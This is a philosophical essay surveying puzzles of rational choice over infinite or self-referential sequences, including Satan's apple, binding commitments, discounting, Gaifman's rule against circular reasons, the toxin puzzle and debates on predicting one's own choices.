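Donald's mistake is to judge each deal without asking which later deals he will accept. What he should do instead depends on details the story leaves out, such as what happens when he refuses. If God would offer the same deal again once Donald had used up his days in Heaven, Donald could alternate forever between one day in Hell and two in Heaven. If a refusal ends the offers for good, he is in the same position as the agent with the growing reward, except that waiting forever is far worse than getting nothing. He should accept a deal if and only if he will refuse a later one.

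### Satan's apple

The paper's harder case doesn't depend on any such mistake. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take whichever she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden, though she still gets to eat them. If she takes finitely many, there is no penalty. She wants above all to stay in the Garden, and after that to eat as much apple as she can.

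Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, puts numbers on the case. The first piece is half the apple and worth 1/2 to Eve, the second is worth 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on, while expulsion costs her 10. Satan offers the second piece 30 seconds after the first, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so he gets through all of them within a minute of the first offer. Eve's total depends on the first piece as follows:

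| Other pieces she takes | Refuses piece 1 | Takes piece 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.5 |
| pieces 2 to 10 | 0.499 | 0.999 |
| all of them | −9.5 | −9 |

Whatever else Eve does, taking the first piece adds 0.5 and taking the second adds 0.25. Every piece is worth taking, so she takes them all and ends up with −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing everything.

If the penalty applied to anyone who took more than 100 pieces, Eve would take the first 100 and refuse the next one, because she would lose the Garden by taking it. When the penalty applies only to taking infinitely many pieces, no single piece determines whether she is penalized.

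A different mechanism keeps Donald in Hell. His choice is part of an ungrounded regress, since each deal is worth accepting only if a later self refuses one. Eve doesn't need to know anything about her later selves, because each of her choices is a base case. The only consistent pattern is for her to take everything. Unlike Alice in Bacon's puzzle about the chocolates, Eve can follow her rule every time, but she loses the Garden by doing so.

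*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014) describes the general phenomenon as a discontinuity at infinity. Each additional piece makes Eve better off. As she takes more pieces, she gets closer to taking them all, and the value of her choice approaches 1. But taking every piece is worth −9. The paper compares this to circular preferences, where someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Eve improves her position at every step and still ends up worse off than when she started, although nothing is obviously wrong with her preferences.

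### Deciding all at once or piece by piece

Suppose Eve has to choose all her pieces in one decision. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that she doesn't have to take the first piece just because having it is better whatever else she takes. That inference is sound when there are finitely many options. If you are choosing an outfit for a party, and your green trousers go better than your other trousers with anything else you might wear, you should wear the green trousers. One of the finitely many outfits must be the best, and it must include the green trousers, because otherwise you could improve it by switching to them. Eve has no best set of pieces, so this argument doesn't apply to her. She can compare whole sets and choose a good one, such as the first million pieces.

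If she has to decide piece by piece, the answer depends on how she thinks each choice will affect the later ones. If she is sure that taking the first piece would lead her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse all the rest, she should refuse it. But if she is always sure that her present choice won't influence any other, the paper concludes that she is rationally required to take every piece, and so to lose the Garden.

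To make this easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles. Each is in charge of one piece and cares only about Eve. Adviser 37 can't influence the others. Whatever they do, Eve is better off with piece 37 than without it, so the adviser should recommend taking it. All the other advisers are in the same position.

Adviser 37 might think that the others reason the same way, so that refusing the piece would be a sign that they refuse theirs. Under *evidential decision theory*, this is a reason to refuse, because the value of an act depends partly on what it indicates. Arntzenius and colleagues don't think it is a reason, because they accept *causal decision theory*, under which only what an act brings about matters.

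Making a plan at the start doesn't save Eve either. She might decide to take a million pieces and then stop. But when Satan offers the next piece, she will again be better off taking it, and nothing prevents her from changing her mind.

A plan can be enough when the later selves have no reason to break it. In another example from the paper, Fred says 0 or 1 on each of infinitely many occasions, and wins a prize if he says 1 infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he has no reason to say either number. If he can form an intention to say 1 every time, and this makes him more likely to do so, it would be irrational not to form it. Fred's later selves lose nothing by keeping to the plan, whereas each of Eve's would have to give up some apple.

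### The power to bind oneself

Eve could stay in the Garden if she could irrevocably commit to taking the first million pieces and no others. People usually recommend such commitments to those who expect temptation to change what they want, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. Eve would benefit from one even though her values never change and she never makes a mistake. On this view, an agent that can't bind itself may face ruin because it lacks that ability, not because it is irrational.

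The commitment has to be extremely reliable. Arntzenius and colleagues, who credit the point to Jamie Dreier, suppose that Eve resolves to refuse all further pieces but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of slipping at each offer. Over infinitely many offers, she is practically certain to slip infinitely often and so lose the Garden.

Meacham objects that this defence excuses too much. Being omniscient would also help an agent, but a decision rule that leads agents who aren't omniscient to choose badly is still at fault. A version of the story in which Eve can bind herself is a different problem, and we learn little about the original one from her success there. Causal decision theory also fails by its own standard, because if Eve could choose which rule her later selves would follow, the theory implies that she should prefer a rule under which she takes only the first 100 pieces.

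The objection is strong, because an agent that follows such a rule doesn't need any special power to bind itself. But under the rule Eve must refuse the 101st piece even though taking it would do her no harm, and she has to be the kind of agent that treats the rule as reason enough to refuse. Updateless decision theory provides that reason, since she would have wanted to commit to such a rule in advance. It doesn't determine which commitment she should choose, since taking 101 pieces would have been better than taking 100.

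Agents don't always want the power to bind themselves. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz describes a game in which a predictor foresees an agent's decisions but not the results of coin tosses. The agent can take a closed box alone, take it together with an empty box, or let a coin toss decide between the two. The closed box contains $100 if the predictor foresaw that the agent would decide to take it alone. The agent then bets on whether the predictor foresaw how many boxes it took. A bet that the predictor was right wins $25 or loses $75, and the opposite bet wins $75 or loses $25.

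If the agent chooses one step at a time, it can take the closed box alone and bet that the predictor was right, which pays $125, but it can't settle on this plan if it has to choose a whole plan. Once it intends to take the closed box alone, it expects the $100 to be there already, so taking both boxes and betting against the predictor looks better, at $175. The only plan it can settle on is to toss the coin and bet against the predictor, which pays $75 on average. Schwarz calls the situation unusual because the predictor leaves the agent with worse options when the agent can choose a whole plan.

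*Money-Pump Arguments* offers another reply, that agents who maximise expected utility avoid exploitation even in an infinite series of offers, as long as they use foresight. Foresight could help Donald. If he expected his later selves to accept every deal, he would refuse the first one and stay out of Hell. It is harder to see how foresight could help Eve when her choices don't influence each other, because she can foresee the whole disaster and still have nothing to gain by refusing any particular piece.

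### Settling for enough

When there is no best option, an agent might settle for one that is nearly the best. This works well if Eve chooses all her pieces at once. Every choice is worth less than 1, but the first ten pieces are worth 0.999.

If pressing the button on day t pays t units, no payment is nearly the best, because infinitely many others are larger. Arntzenius and colleagues think that an agent can then only rank its options. Asking for two more years of life is better than asking for one, but there is no answer to how many it should ask for. Meacham instead lets the agent take any option above some very high threshold. The threshold is arbitrary, but a rule like this does get the button pressed. Suppose every self regards 1,000 units as enough. The selves wait until day 1,000. From then on, each may press, and may wait only if a later self will press. Many patterns of choices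 fit this rule, but in all of them a self presses on day 1,000 or later.

An agent can also choose the day at random. Suppose it tosses a coin on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and presses when the coin first lands heads. It is practically certain to press eventually, and its average payment is 2/2 + 4/4 + 8/8 + ..., which is infinite. But pressing one day after the first heads would always pay more.

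Settling for a good enough option doesn't help Eve if she decides piece by piece. Meacham's threshold applies only when there is no best option, but each time Satan offers a piece, Eve can take it or refuse it, and taking it is better.

### Rejecting unbounded rewards

The problem may be that rewards can grow without limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to the theory that a rational agent maximises expected utility.

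A limit on how much anything can matter would solve some of these puzzles. In one puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues, a man tosses a coin until it lands tails and offers a gambler infinitely many bets. The first bet wins $3 if tails comes on the first toss. The second loses $4 in that case but wins $9 if tails comes on the second toss. The third loses $10 if tails comes on the second toss but wins $21 if it comes on the third, and so on. Each bet is favourable on average, but a gambler who takes them all loses $1 no matter which toss lands tails. The bets stay favourable only because each prize is more than double the one before, so a limit on the value of money would make the later ones unattractive.

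The paper argues against such a limit with the example of Methuselah, a man who would give up a guaranteed dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if the extra life were long enough. His preferences seem coherent, but no limited scale of value can represent them.

Limiting how good or bad outcomes can be wouldn't solve the other problems. Every outcome in Satan's apple is worth between −10 and 1. The button that gives 1 − (1/2)ᵗ also has bounded rewards, and there is still no best day to press it.

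### What discounting does

Discounting gives the agent a best day to collect the growing reward. Suppose again that pressing the button on day t yields t units, but that each day of delay multiplies the reward's value by 0.9. At the start, the agent then values pressing on day t at t × 0.9ᵗ.

| Day of the press | Payment | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.95 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.49 |
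| 10 | 10 | 3.49 |
| 11 | 11 | 3.45 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.43 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.26 |

Waiting from day t to day t + 1 multiplies the value by 0.9(t + 1)/t. This is more than 1 before day 9, equal to 1 on day 9, and less than 1 after that, so days 9 and 10 are tied as the best days to press. From day 10 on, pressing at once is best whatever later selves would do. Day 10 is therefore a base case, and earlier selves can rely on it. Because the discount rate is constant, later selves also agree with earlier ones about when to press.

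Discounting is a real solution if the factor of 0.9 describes something in the agent's situation, such as a 10% chance each day that the button will break. Or the agent might be able to invest the payment at about 11% a day, so waiting for a larger one means giving up interest. An owner of EverBetter Wine who might die before opening it also has a reason to drink it at some point. Other agents care less about the future, and for them discounting correctly describes what they want.

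But the agent in the original problem had a perfectly reliable button and didn't mind waiting. If we discount its reward just to get an answer, we are solving a different problem, and the answer depends entirely on the discount factor we chose. With 0.99 the best days are 99 and 100, and with 0.999 they are 999 and 1,000. As the factor approaches 1, the best day gets later without limit, as it does when a deadline is pushed back, so we can't find an answer for the patient agent this way.

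Discounting also fails if the reward grows fast enough. If the payment rises by 12% a day, waiting a day multiplies its discounted value by 1.12 × 0.9 = 1.008, so there is again no best day.

Discounting doesn't help Eve. It worked for the agents with oracles because nothing they did after a certain day could make much difference. Eve's later pieces are tiny, but however many she has already decided about, her choices about the rest can still lose her 10 units. Discounting the apple would make each piece worth a little less without giving her a reason to refuse it. Slowing Satan's offers to one a day would help, because there would never be a time when she had taken infinitely many pieces, and he could never expel her.

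## Forecasts of one's own choice: Adam's boxes and Cassandra's warning

An agent deciding when to press a button needs forecasts of what it will do on later days. A forecast can also be about the choice someone is making now, and that choice may then depend on itself even when no later day is involved. Gaifman describes two puzzles of this kind.

In the first, Mr Z. shows Adam two boxes with $10 in each. Adam can take the left-hand box or both. Z. promises a $100 bonus if Adam acts irrationally, which means choosing one option while believing the other is better. Adam knows that Z. is honest and reasons perfectly.

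Without the bonus, Adam would take both boxes. With it, taking one box looks better, because giving up $10 seems irrational and would earn him the $100 bonus. But if he takes one box because he expects $110, he is acting rationally and gets no bonus. Taking both boxes then seems irrational, and so seems to earn the bonus, but if he takes them for that reason, he is again acting rationally and gets no bonus. Whatever he chooses, he immediately wishes he had chosen the other option. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because if he tosses it as the sensible thing to do, he still gets no bonus and would have done better to take both boxes.

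Gaifman answers that Adam should reason as if Z. had never mentioned a bonus, and take the $20. The promise still has meaning, because if Adam took one box on a whim, Z. could see that he had acted irrationally and would pay him. But Adam can't use the promise while he is working out what to do.

The same is true if Z. offers the bonus for acting rationally. Adam then takes both boxes and gets $120, but the bonus gives him no extra reason to take them. If the second box were locked, he shouldn't pay someone $11 to open it, even though more than $100 seems to be at stake. Paying $11 for $10 would be irrational, so he would lose the bonus too. The two versions of the offer are analogous to the liar and the truth-teller.

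### Cassandra's second prediction

In the other puzzle, Clive asks his friend Eve for a loan of $1,000 and promises to repay it in a couple of weeks with $500 on top. Cassandra, who is known for predicting people's behaviour, warns Eve that Clive probably won't keep his promise. She also predicts that Eve will lend him the money anyway.

Refusing the loan is worth 0 to Eve. Gaifman gives these figures for lending:

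| Result | Value to Eve | Eve's probability | Cassandra's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clive repays with interest | 13 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Clive repays without interest | 7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Eve loses the money | −16 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

On Eve's own probabilities, lending is worth 8.9. On Cassandra's, it is worth −3.3. Eve gives Cassandra's opinion a weight of 0.8 because of her good record, and her own a weight of 0.2:

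0.2 × 8.9 + 0.8 × (−3.3) = −0.86

So she should refuse. But if she refuses, Cassandra's second prediction is false, and a forecaster who has just made a mistake deserves less weight. Suppose the weight drops to 0.7:

0.3 × 8.9 + 0.7 × (−3.3) = 0.36

Now she should lend. But if she lends, the second prediction comes true, Cassandra's weight rises above 0.8, and lending looks even worse than it did at first. Lending is the better choice only when the weight is below about 0.73, and each choice moves the weight to the side where the other choice is better.

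The puzzle arises even if Eve uses a simple rule. Suppose she follows the advice of anyone whose predictions have been right at least 80% of the time, and otherwise follows her own inclination, which is to lend. Cassandra has been right seven times out of eight. If Eve refuses, Cassandra's record becomes seven out of nine, or 78%, and Eve should have followed her inclination. If she lends, the record becomes eight out of nine, or 89%, and she should have followed the advice.

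Gaifman thinks Eve should refuse. She can't use Cassandra's advice to guide her choice and also use that choice as evidence of how good the advice is. The failed prediction will count against Cassandra the next time Eve asks her for advice, but Eve should not consider it in this decision.

### A rule against circular reasons

Gaifman draws a general rule from these cases. A person's reasons for choosing an act may refer to the act and its alternatives, but not, even indirectly, to the choosing itself.

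Gaifman argues for the rule directly and treats the paradoxes only as supporting evidence. Suppose Z. offers you $100 to stand up, which gives you a reason to stand. If he instead offers you $100 for *choosing* to stand, you can stand up, perhaps with visible effort to show him you meant it, but you can't also try to have chosen it. As Gaifman puts it, "I can bring about A, but I cannot bring about my reasons." A choice rests on its reasons, so if one of those reasons is the choice itself, the choice rests partly on nothing, as does the truth of the truth-teller sentence.

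There is one exception. You might meet a friend at the airport so that she will know you chose to come, even though she can easily find her own way. Your reason then refers to your choice, but only as something she will learn about.

One proposed counterexample to Gaifman's rule turns an ancient story into a game. A crocodile has seized a child and promises the mother that it will return the child if and only if she correctly guesses what it will do. She guesses that it will keep the child. If it does, she was right, and it should have returned the child. If it returns the child, she was wrong, and it should have kept it. In the game, the equilibrium choice is supposed to satisfy the rule and still depend on itself. The original story suggests how this might happen, since the promise refers only to whether the child goes back, which the rule allows, and not to the crocodile's choice. Gaifman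 could reply that for the crocodile, returning the child is the same as choosing to return it, but then it is harder to say which references to an act are harmless.

Gaifman explicitly allows an agent's reasons to refer to its future choices. An endless forward chain obeys his rule because each choice refers only to later ones, never to itself. But some of these chains have no consistent pattern of choices. One example is an agent that, at every step, presses a button exactly when none of its later selves will.

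The rule also seems to forbid some circles that cause no problem. The forgetful agent with the red and green buttons chose green in each round if it could prove that it would choose green in the other. Each choice refers indirectly to itself, yet only one pattern of choices is consistent with the rules, and it is the best one. So avoiding circles is good advice for Adam and Eve, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a set of rules to have a consistent pattern.

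### Betting on what one is about to do

Gaifman's rule implies that when people are making a choice, the probability that they will choose an option can't be one of their reasons for choosing it. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi went further and argued that people should have no such probability while they are deciding, a view Levi summed up as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

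Their main argument concerns bets, a standard way to measure probabilities. If you are equally willing to buy or sell a bet at a price of $45, and it pays $100 if it wins, your probability that it wins is 45%.

Spohn pointed out that this method fails for your own present choice. Suppose you are choosing between red and white wine, and the white is worth $4 more to you. Someone offers you a bet that costs $10 and pays $15 if you order the red. You can take the bet, order the red and gain $5, which is more than the $4 you lose on the wine. If the bet instead cost $4 and paid $6, you would gain only $2, so you would decline it, even though the odds are the same. Your answers reveal how much you prefer white wine, not how likely you think you are to order red.

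Levi's version leads to a stronger conclusion. Suppose the bet pays $100 if you order the white, which you prefer anyway. You can buy the bet and then win it by ordering the white, so you would pay up to $100 for it. If the most you would pay measures your probability, you are certain that you will order the white. But Levi holds that an act you are certain not to choose isn't an option for you. The red would then not be an option, and by the same reasoning nobody would ever have an irrational option, so principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. To avoid this result, Levi denies that you should have a probability for your choice.

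Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, replied that being willing to do two things together doesn't imply being willing to do one of them on its own. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but if he has any doubt that he will change lanes, he won't want to accelerate. Likewise, if you have any doubt that you will order the white, you won't pay $100 for a bet that can return at most $100.

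He agrees that ordinary bets can't measure these probabilities, because the offer of a bet gives you a new reason to act, but this shows only that bets are a poor measure here. He describes a better one, in which you agree to a bet on your choice at a stated price without knowing whether you will be the buyer or the seller. This gives you no reason to prefer either wine. If you judge the agreement by its worst case, you will accept it only when the price, as a fraction of the payout, equals the probability you give to that choice. He admits that people are rarely this uncertain about which side of a bet they will get.

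Rabinowicz also thinks these probabilities can be useful. Someone who is very unlikely to choose an unattractive option can save time by not considering it carefully. Changing probabilities can also explain why people waver. If a man believes Death has predicted where he will go, then whenever he leans towards one city, he thinks Death is waiting there, and the other city looks safer.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answered that his argument rules out the doubt Rabinowicz describes. In his view, you control both the bet and the order, so buying the bet and ordering the white is one of your options. If you are unsure whether you will order the white after buying the bet, you are treating the order as something that will happen to you rather than deciding on it. Levi added that he was not calling such probabilities incoherent. Someone may have them while deciding,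 but they are a "useless epiphenomenon" that should play no part in calculating an option's value.

### When the probabilities disappear

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, objects that on the view of Levi and Spohn, probabilities would have to come and go for no good reason. In the afternoon you may think it 50% likely that you will have red wine at dinner. On their view, that probability has to vanish when you open the wine list at seven o'clock and begin to decide, although you have learned nothing that counts against it. Once you have decided, it comes back. Yet even while deciding, you surely think you are more likely to order red wine than red wine followed by port, and less likely still to order a glass of petrol.

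Lacking a probability for one choice can also leave you without probabilities for others. Suppose you are choosing between pizza and Chinese food tonight, and you are sure you will make the same choice next Tuesday because your reasons will be the same. If you have no probability for tonight's choice, you can't have one for next Tuesday's either. In a chain of choices that follow the rule "do what you will do tomorrow", each choice is linked to the next in this way, so an agent deciding today couldn't have a probability for any later choice.

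Levi and Spohn's objection to forecasting one's own choices is less damaging than it looks. To decide whether to post a parcel today, you need to know how likely you are to post it tomorrow *if you keep it today*. Levi and Spohn allow such conditional probabilities. They reject a probability that you will keep it today, but the calculation doesn't need one.

Like Hájek, Joyce rejects Levi's thesis in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions* (2002). He agrees that beliefs about a present act don't help to justify it, but he considers them essential to any plausible account of free agency. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), he argued that people who are deciding are free to believe what they want about their own acts, and that their beliefs are so closely tied to the causes of the act that they can create evidence strong enough to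 outweigh any earlier evidence.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that Joyce counts as a belief what Levi would call an intention. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look at the weather, not at your own mind. Similarly, if someone asks whether you will order the red while you are still choosing, you consider whether to order it. Joyce accepts this too, since he holds that people who are still deciding are entitled to ignore evidence about what they are likely to do.

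This seems right about the wine. It doesn't show that people may ignore such evidence about tomorrow, because today's decision may not last until then.

### The toxin puzzle

Levi allowed people to predict their later choices just as they predict other people's. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had made a similar distinction in 1929, writing that someone can ask "Shall I be able to keep it up?" about a future act, but only by "dissociating" their future self.

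Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, from 1983, shows how the forecast of a later choice can limit what a person can decide now. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you qualify, you will get the money tomorrow morning and keep it whether or not you drink.

Most people would gladly be ill for a day in return for a million dollars. But when the time comes to drink, you will already have the money or have missed your chance, and drinking will only make you ill. You can predict this tonight, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink, and without that intention you don't get the money.

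The chain of choices in Kavka's toxin puzzle has a base case, because tomorrow's choice doesn't depend on any later one. But tomorrow you will make the wrong choice from tonight's point of view. A large penalty for not drinking would solve the problem, but Kavka ruled out such arrangements. Gaifman considers a similar offer, in which Z. clamps a device to your head that detects whether you really choose an act. He thinks you can't coherently try to produce an intention just so the device will detect it.

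Updateless decision theory offers a way to get the money. An agent that follows it would have wanted to commit to drinking the toxin, so it will drink, and it can foresee this at midnight. For other agents, the question is whether resolving to do something gives their later selves any reason to do it.

### The runner and the bookmaker

In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler imagine that you are thinking of running a marathon and have an 80% chance of getting a starting place in a lottery. Running a marathon is hard, and the evidence suggests that even if you get a place and nothing outside your control goes wrong, you have only an 80% chance of running. A bookmaker would therefore put the probability that you will run at about 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.

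The difference between 64% and 80% can affect what you do today. Suppose a nonrefundable hotel room near the start costs $70 and is worth $100 to you if you run. If you treat your own choice as settled and allow only for the lottery, you use 80% and expect to gain 0.8 × 100 − 70 = $10 by booking. If you use the bookmaker's 64%, you expect to lose 70 − 0.64 × 100 = $6.

Marušić and Schwenkler think that you should treat the two risks differently. You can decide to run if you get a place, but you can't sensibly decide to run if you run. An injured ankle on the day would give you a reason to stay at home, but merely wanting to stay in bed would not.

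They think you should take the evidence as a sign that running will be difficult, ask whether it is worth the effort, and plan accordingly, perhaps by joining a training group or watching *Chariots of Fire* in the week before the race. But you shouldn't use the evidence to predict whether you will run. A conclusion about who will win an election has to fit facts that exist independently of your reasoning. Whether you run, however, depends on the reasoning that leads you to conclude that you will, so they hold that this conclusion doesn't need the support of evidence.

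They reject the usual calculation of expected value because it would leave you thinking "I will run, though there is a 20% chance that I won't". They also point out that the calculation may never settle, because making a decision changes the probabilities it uses.

But they accept that you don't *know* that you will run. They compare you to someone who has done a long sum correctly but doesn't know the answer, because they have evidence that they often make mistakes.

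In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova replies to Hájek with a similar case. She argues that choosing a wine is too easy to reveal the problem. Her example is a woman who has kept about 30% of her past resolutions to exercise. If the woman believes she will probably give up, she will find it hard to resolve sincerely to run, but if she believes she will succeed, she goes against her evidence. People face the same difficulty when they marry or quit smoking. Vavova's more serious example is a woman deciding on a career in philosophy, where the statistics suggest that she is likely to leave.

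Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but does not rule it out. The runner should treat a 30% chance of winning a place by lottery differently from a 30% chance of sticking to her training, because only the training is up to her. If she bets against herself in both cases, she treats her training as outside her control and may bring about the failure she expects.

She sketches two ways to make this precise. The runner might be more confident of success than her record suggests because success is up to her, or she might treat the record as weaker evidence than the odds of a lottery. The first proposal is weak because keeping her earlier resolutions was also up to the runner, and she kept only 30% of them, so the record already reflects her control. The second is more promising, since people's circumstances and motives change while a lottery's odds do not, but it would justify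 lowering her confidence as often as raising it.

### Managing oneself

In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White defends a larger role for prediction. In his example, it is Mother's Day, and the best thing you could do is call your mother and be kind to her. But you have good reason to expect that if you call, you will say something cruel, which would be worse than not calling. White thinks you should probably send an email instead.

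In his 2015 book *Evidence and Agency*, Marušić called this kind of reasoning an evasion, because it treats something you could decide as something you can only predict. White replies that you are recognising that a decision to be kind, made before the call, might not last through the conversation. You aren't denying responsibility for what you would say, and you would still be to blame for the cruelty.

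Someone who expects to fail may still have good reason to try. White imagines a criminal called Green standing outside a police station. Green thinks if he goes in, he will probably turn round and leave without confessing. It may still be right for him to go in, because confessing matters so much and a failed attempt would do so little harm.

White sees a danger in deciding by expected value alone. Suppose Pierre's friend has told him an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to reveal this one eventually, so he decides to reveal it now, when it will make him popular. Given his forecast, this is better than revealing it later and gaining nothing, but the reasoning looks like an excuse.

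White's solution is to restrict which reasons can justify a second-best plan. A reason doesn't qualify if the reasons for the best plan already outweigh it. Sparing your mother's feelings can justify sending the email, because it was also a reason to call and be kind. Pierre wants to be popular, which was never a good enough reason to betray his friend. His reason could be acceptable if he revealed the secret now because he would otherwise let it slip later, when it would do his friend far more harm.

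This restriction doesn't cover the case of Patty, a smoker who has just resolved to give up but keeps a nearly full packet of cigarettes because she will probably start again and would then save $10. Saving money doesn't conflict with giving up, but keeping the packet makes giving up harder. White isn't sure whether the case calls for another restriction, since throwing the packet away would improve her chances of giving up, and that benefit may already outweigh the $10.

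### Being certain and still having to decide

Hieronymi's *Prediction and Decision* (2026) begins with cases where predicting your own choice causes no trouble. You may be certain that you will accept a job or marry your partner before you have decided to, and your best friend may be certain too, for the same reasons. Being certain doesn't prevent you from deciding or replace the decision.

She separates being certain about an outcome from being unable to affect it. If you have a 30% chance of developing an untreatable illness, the outcome is uncertain, but no decision of yours will change it. You can be certain that you will get married, but only because you will decide to go through with it. To make a decision, you have to believe that the outcome depends on you, but you can already be certain what it will be.

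One of her examples is a woman who pays neuroscientists to make her decide, using a chip in her brain, to go for a walk at 7:30 every morning. One cold morning she chooses to stay on the sofa, although she is still sure they will change her mind. At 7:30 she thinks she may as well go. Her forecast was right all along, but she still had to make the decision.

Confidence in one's later resolve can even be a reason to begin. Someone might expose wrongdoing at work, or adopt a child, partly because she is sure she won't give up when things get hard. If that is acceptable, then doubts about one's resolve can't be inappropriate just because they are predictions. Hieronymi's example is Professor Procrastinate, a stock character in philosophy, who should write a review but knows he won't. His trouble is that he predicts he will do one thing but wants himself to do another. He might make a side bet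 that gives him a stronger reason to finish, or decline the invitation. Hieronymi thinks that simply resolving harder would be irresponsible.

### Resolutions that rely on later resolutions

Giving up smoking has no last day, unlike training for a marathon, which ends with the race. Suppose a smoker thinks that a day without cigarettes is worth the misery only if she also abstains the next day, and expects to think the same every day. Always abstaining and always smoking are both consistent with this view. Can she settle which one she does by resolving to give up for good?

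On Marušić and Schwenkler's view, it can. She may conclude from her reasons for giving up that she will abstain from now on, without first finding evidence that she will. A later craving gives her no reason to reconsider. If every later self treats the question as closed, the resolution functions much like a base case, but tomorrow's self still has to choose and could reopen the question.

The same freedom is dangerous for someone like Akerlof with his unposted box of clothes. Posting it was up to him, so on this view he could decide to do it without evidence that he would, and despite months of evidence that he wouldn't. Marušić and Schwenkler could tell him to plan for the difficulty, and they could deny that he knew he would post the box. But they don't think good practical reasoning has to end in knowledge, so his lack of knowledge wouldn't stop him from deciding to wait.

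White's approach does better here. If Akerlof estimates from his record that there is a 5% chance he will post the box tomorrow, his forecast doesn't depend on what he will do the day after. The record serves as a base case, from which he can conclude that he should post the box today. White's restriction on reasons doesn't rule this out, since the purpose of the original plan was to get the clothes to his friend.

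A record is less reliable when the task recurs. Suppose someone has to submit an expenses claim every week and always puts it off. When she takes her poor record seriously, she starts submitting each claim at once. After a few months her record is excellent, so she trusts herself to do the next one tomorrow and begins to put it off again. This cycle is Cassandra's puzzle spread over several months, with the record in place of the forecaster. Gaifman's rule doesn't exclude it, because each choice refers only to past and future choices. She can avoid the cycle by noticing that her good record comes from weeks when she didn't rely on submitting the claim the next day.

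On Hieronymi's account, confidence in a later self can support an earlier decision, but whether it supplies a base case depends on where the confidence comes from. A whistle-blower's friends, for example, may have seen her hold out under pressure before, which is evidence about her that doesn't depend on how confident she will be next month.

The agent in the procrastination paradox is also confident in its later selves. It predicts that one of them will press the button, which is what it wants, so it doesn't face Professor Procrastinate's conflict. But its confidence comes only from trusting the next self's reasoning, so the reasoning has no base case.
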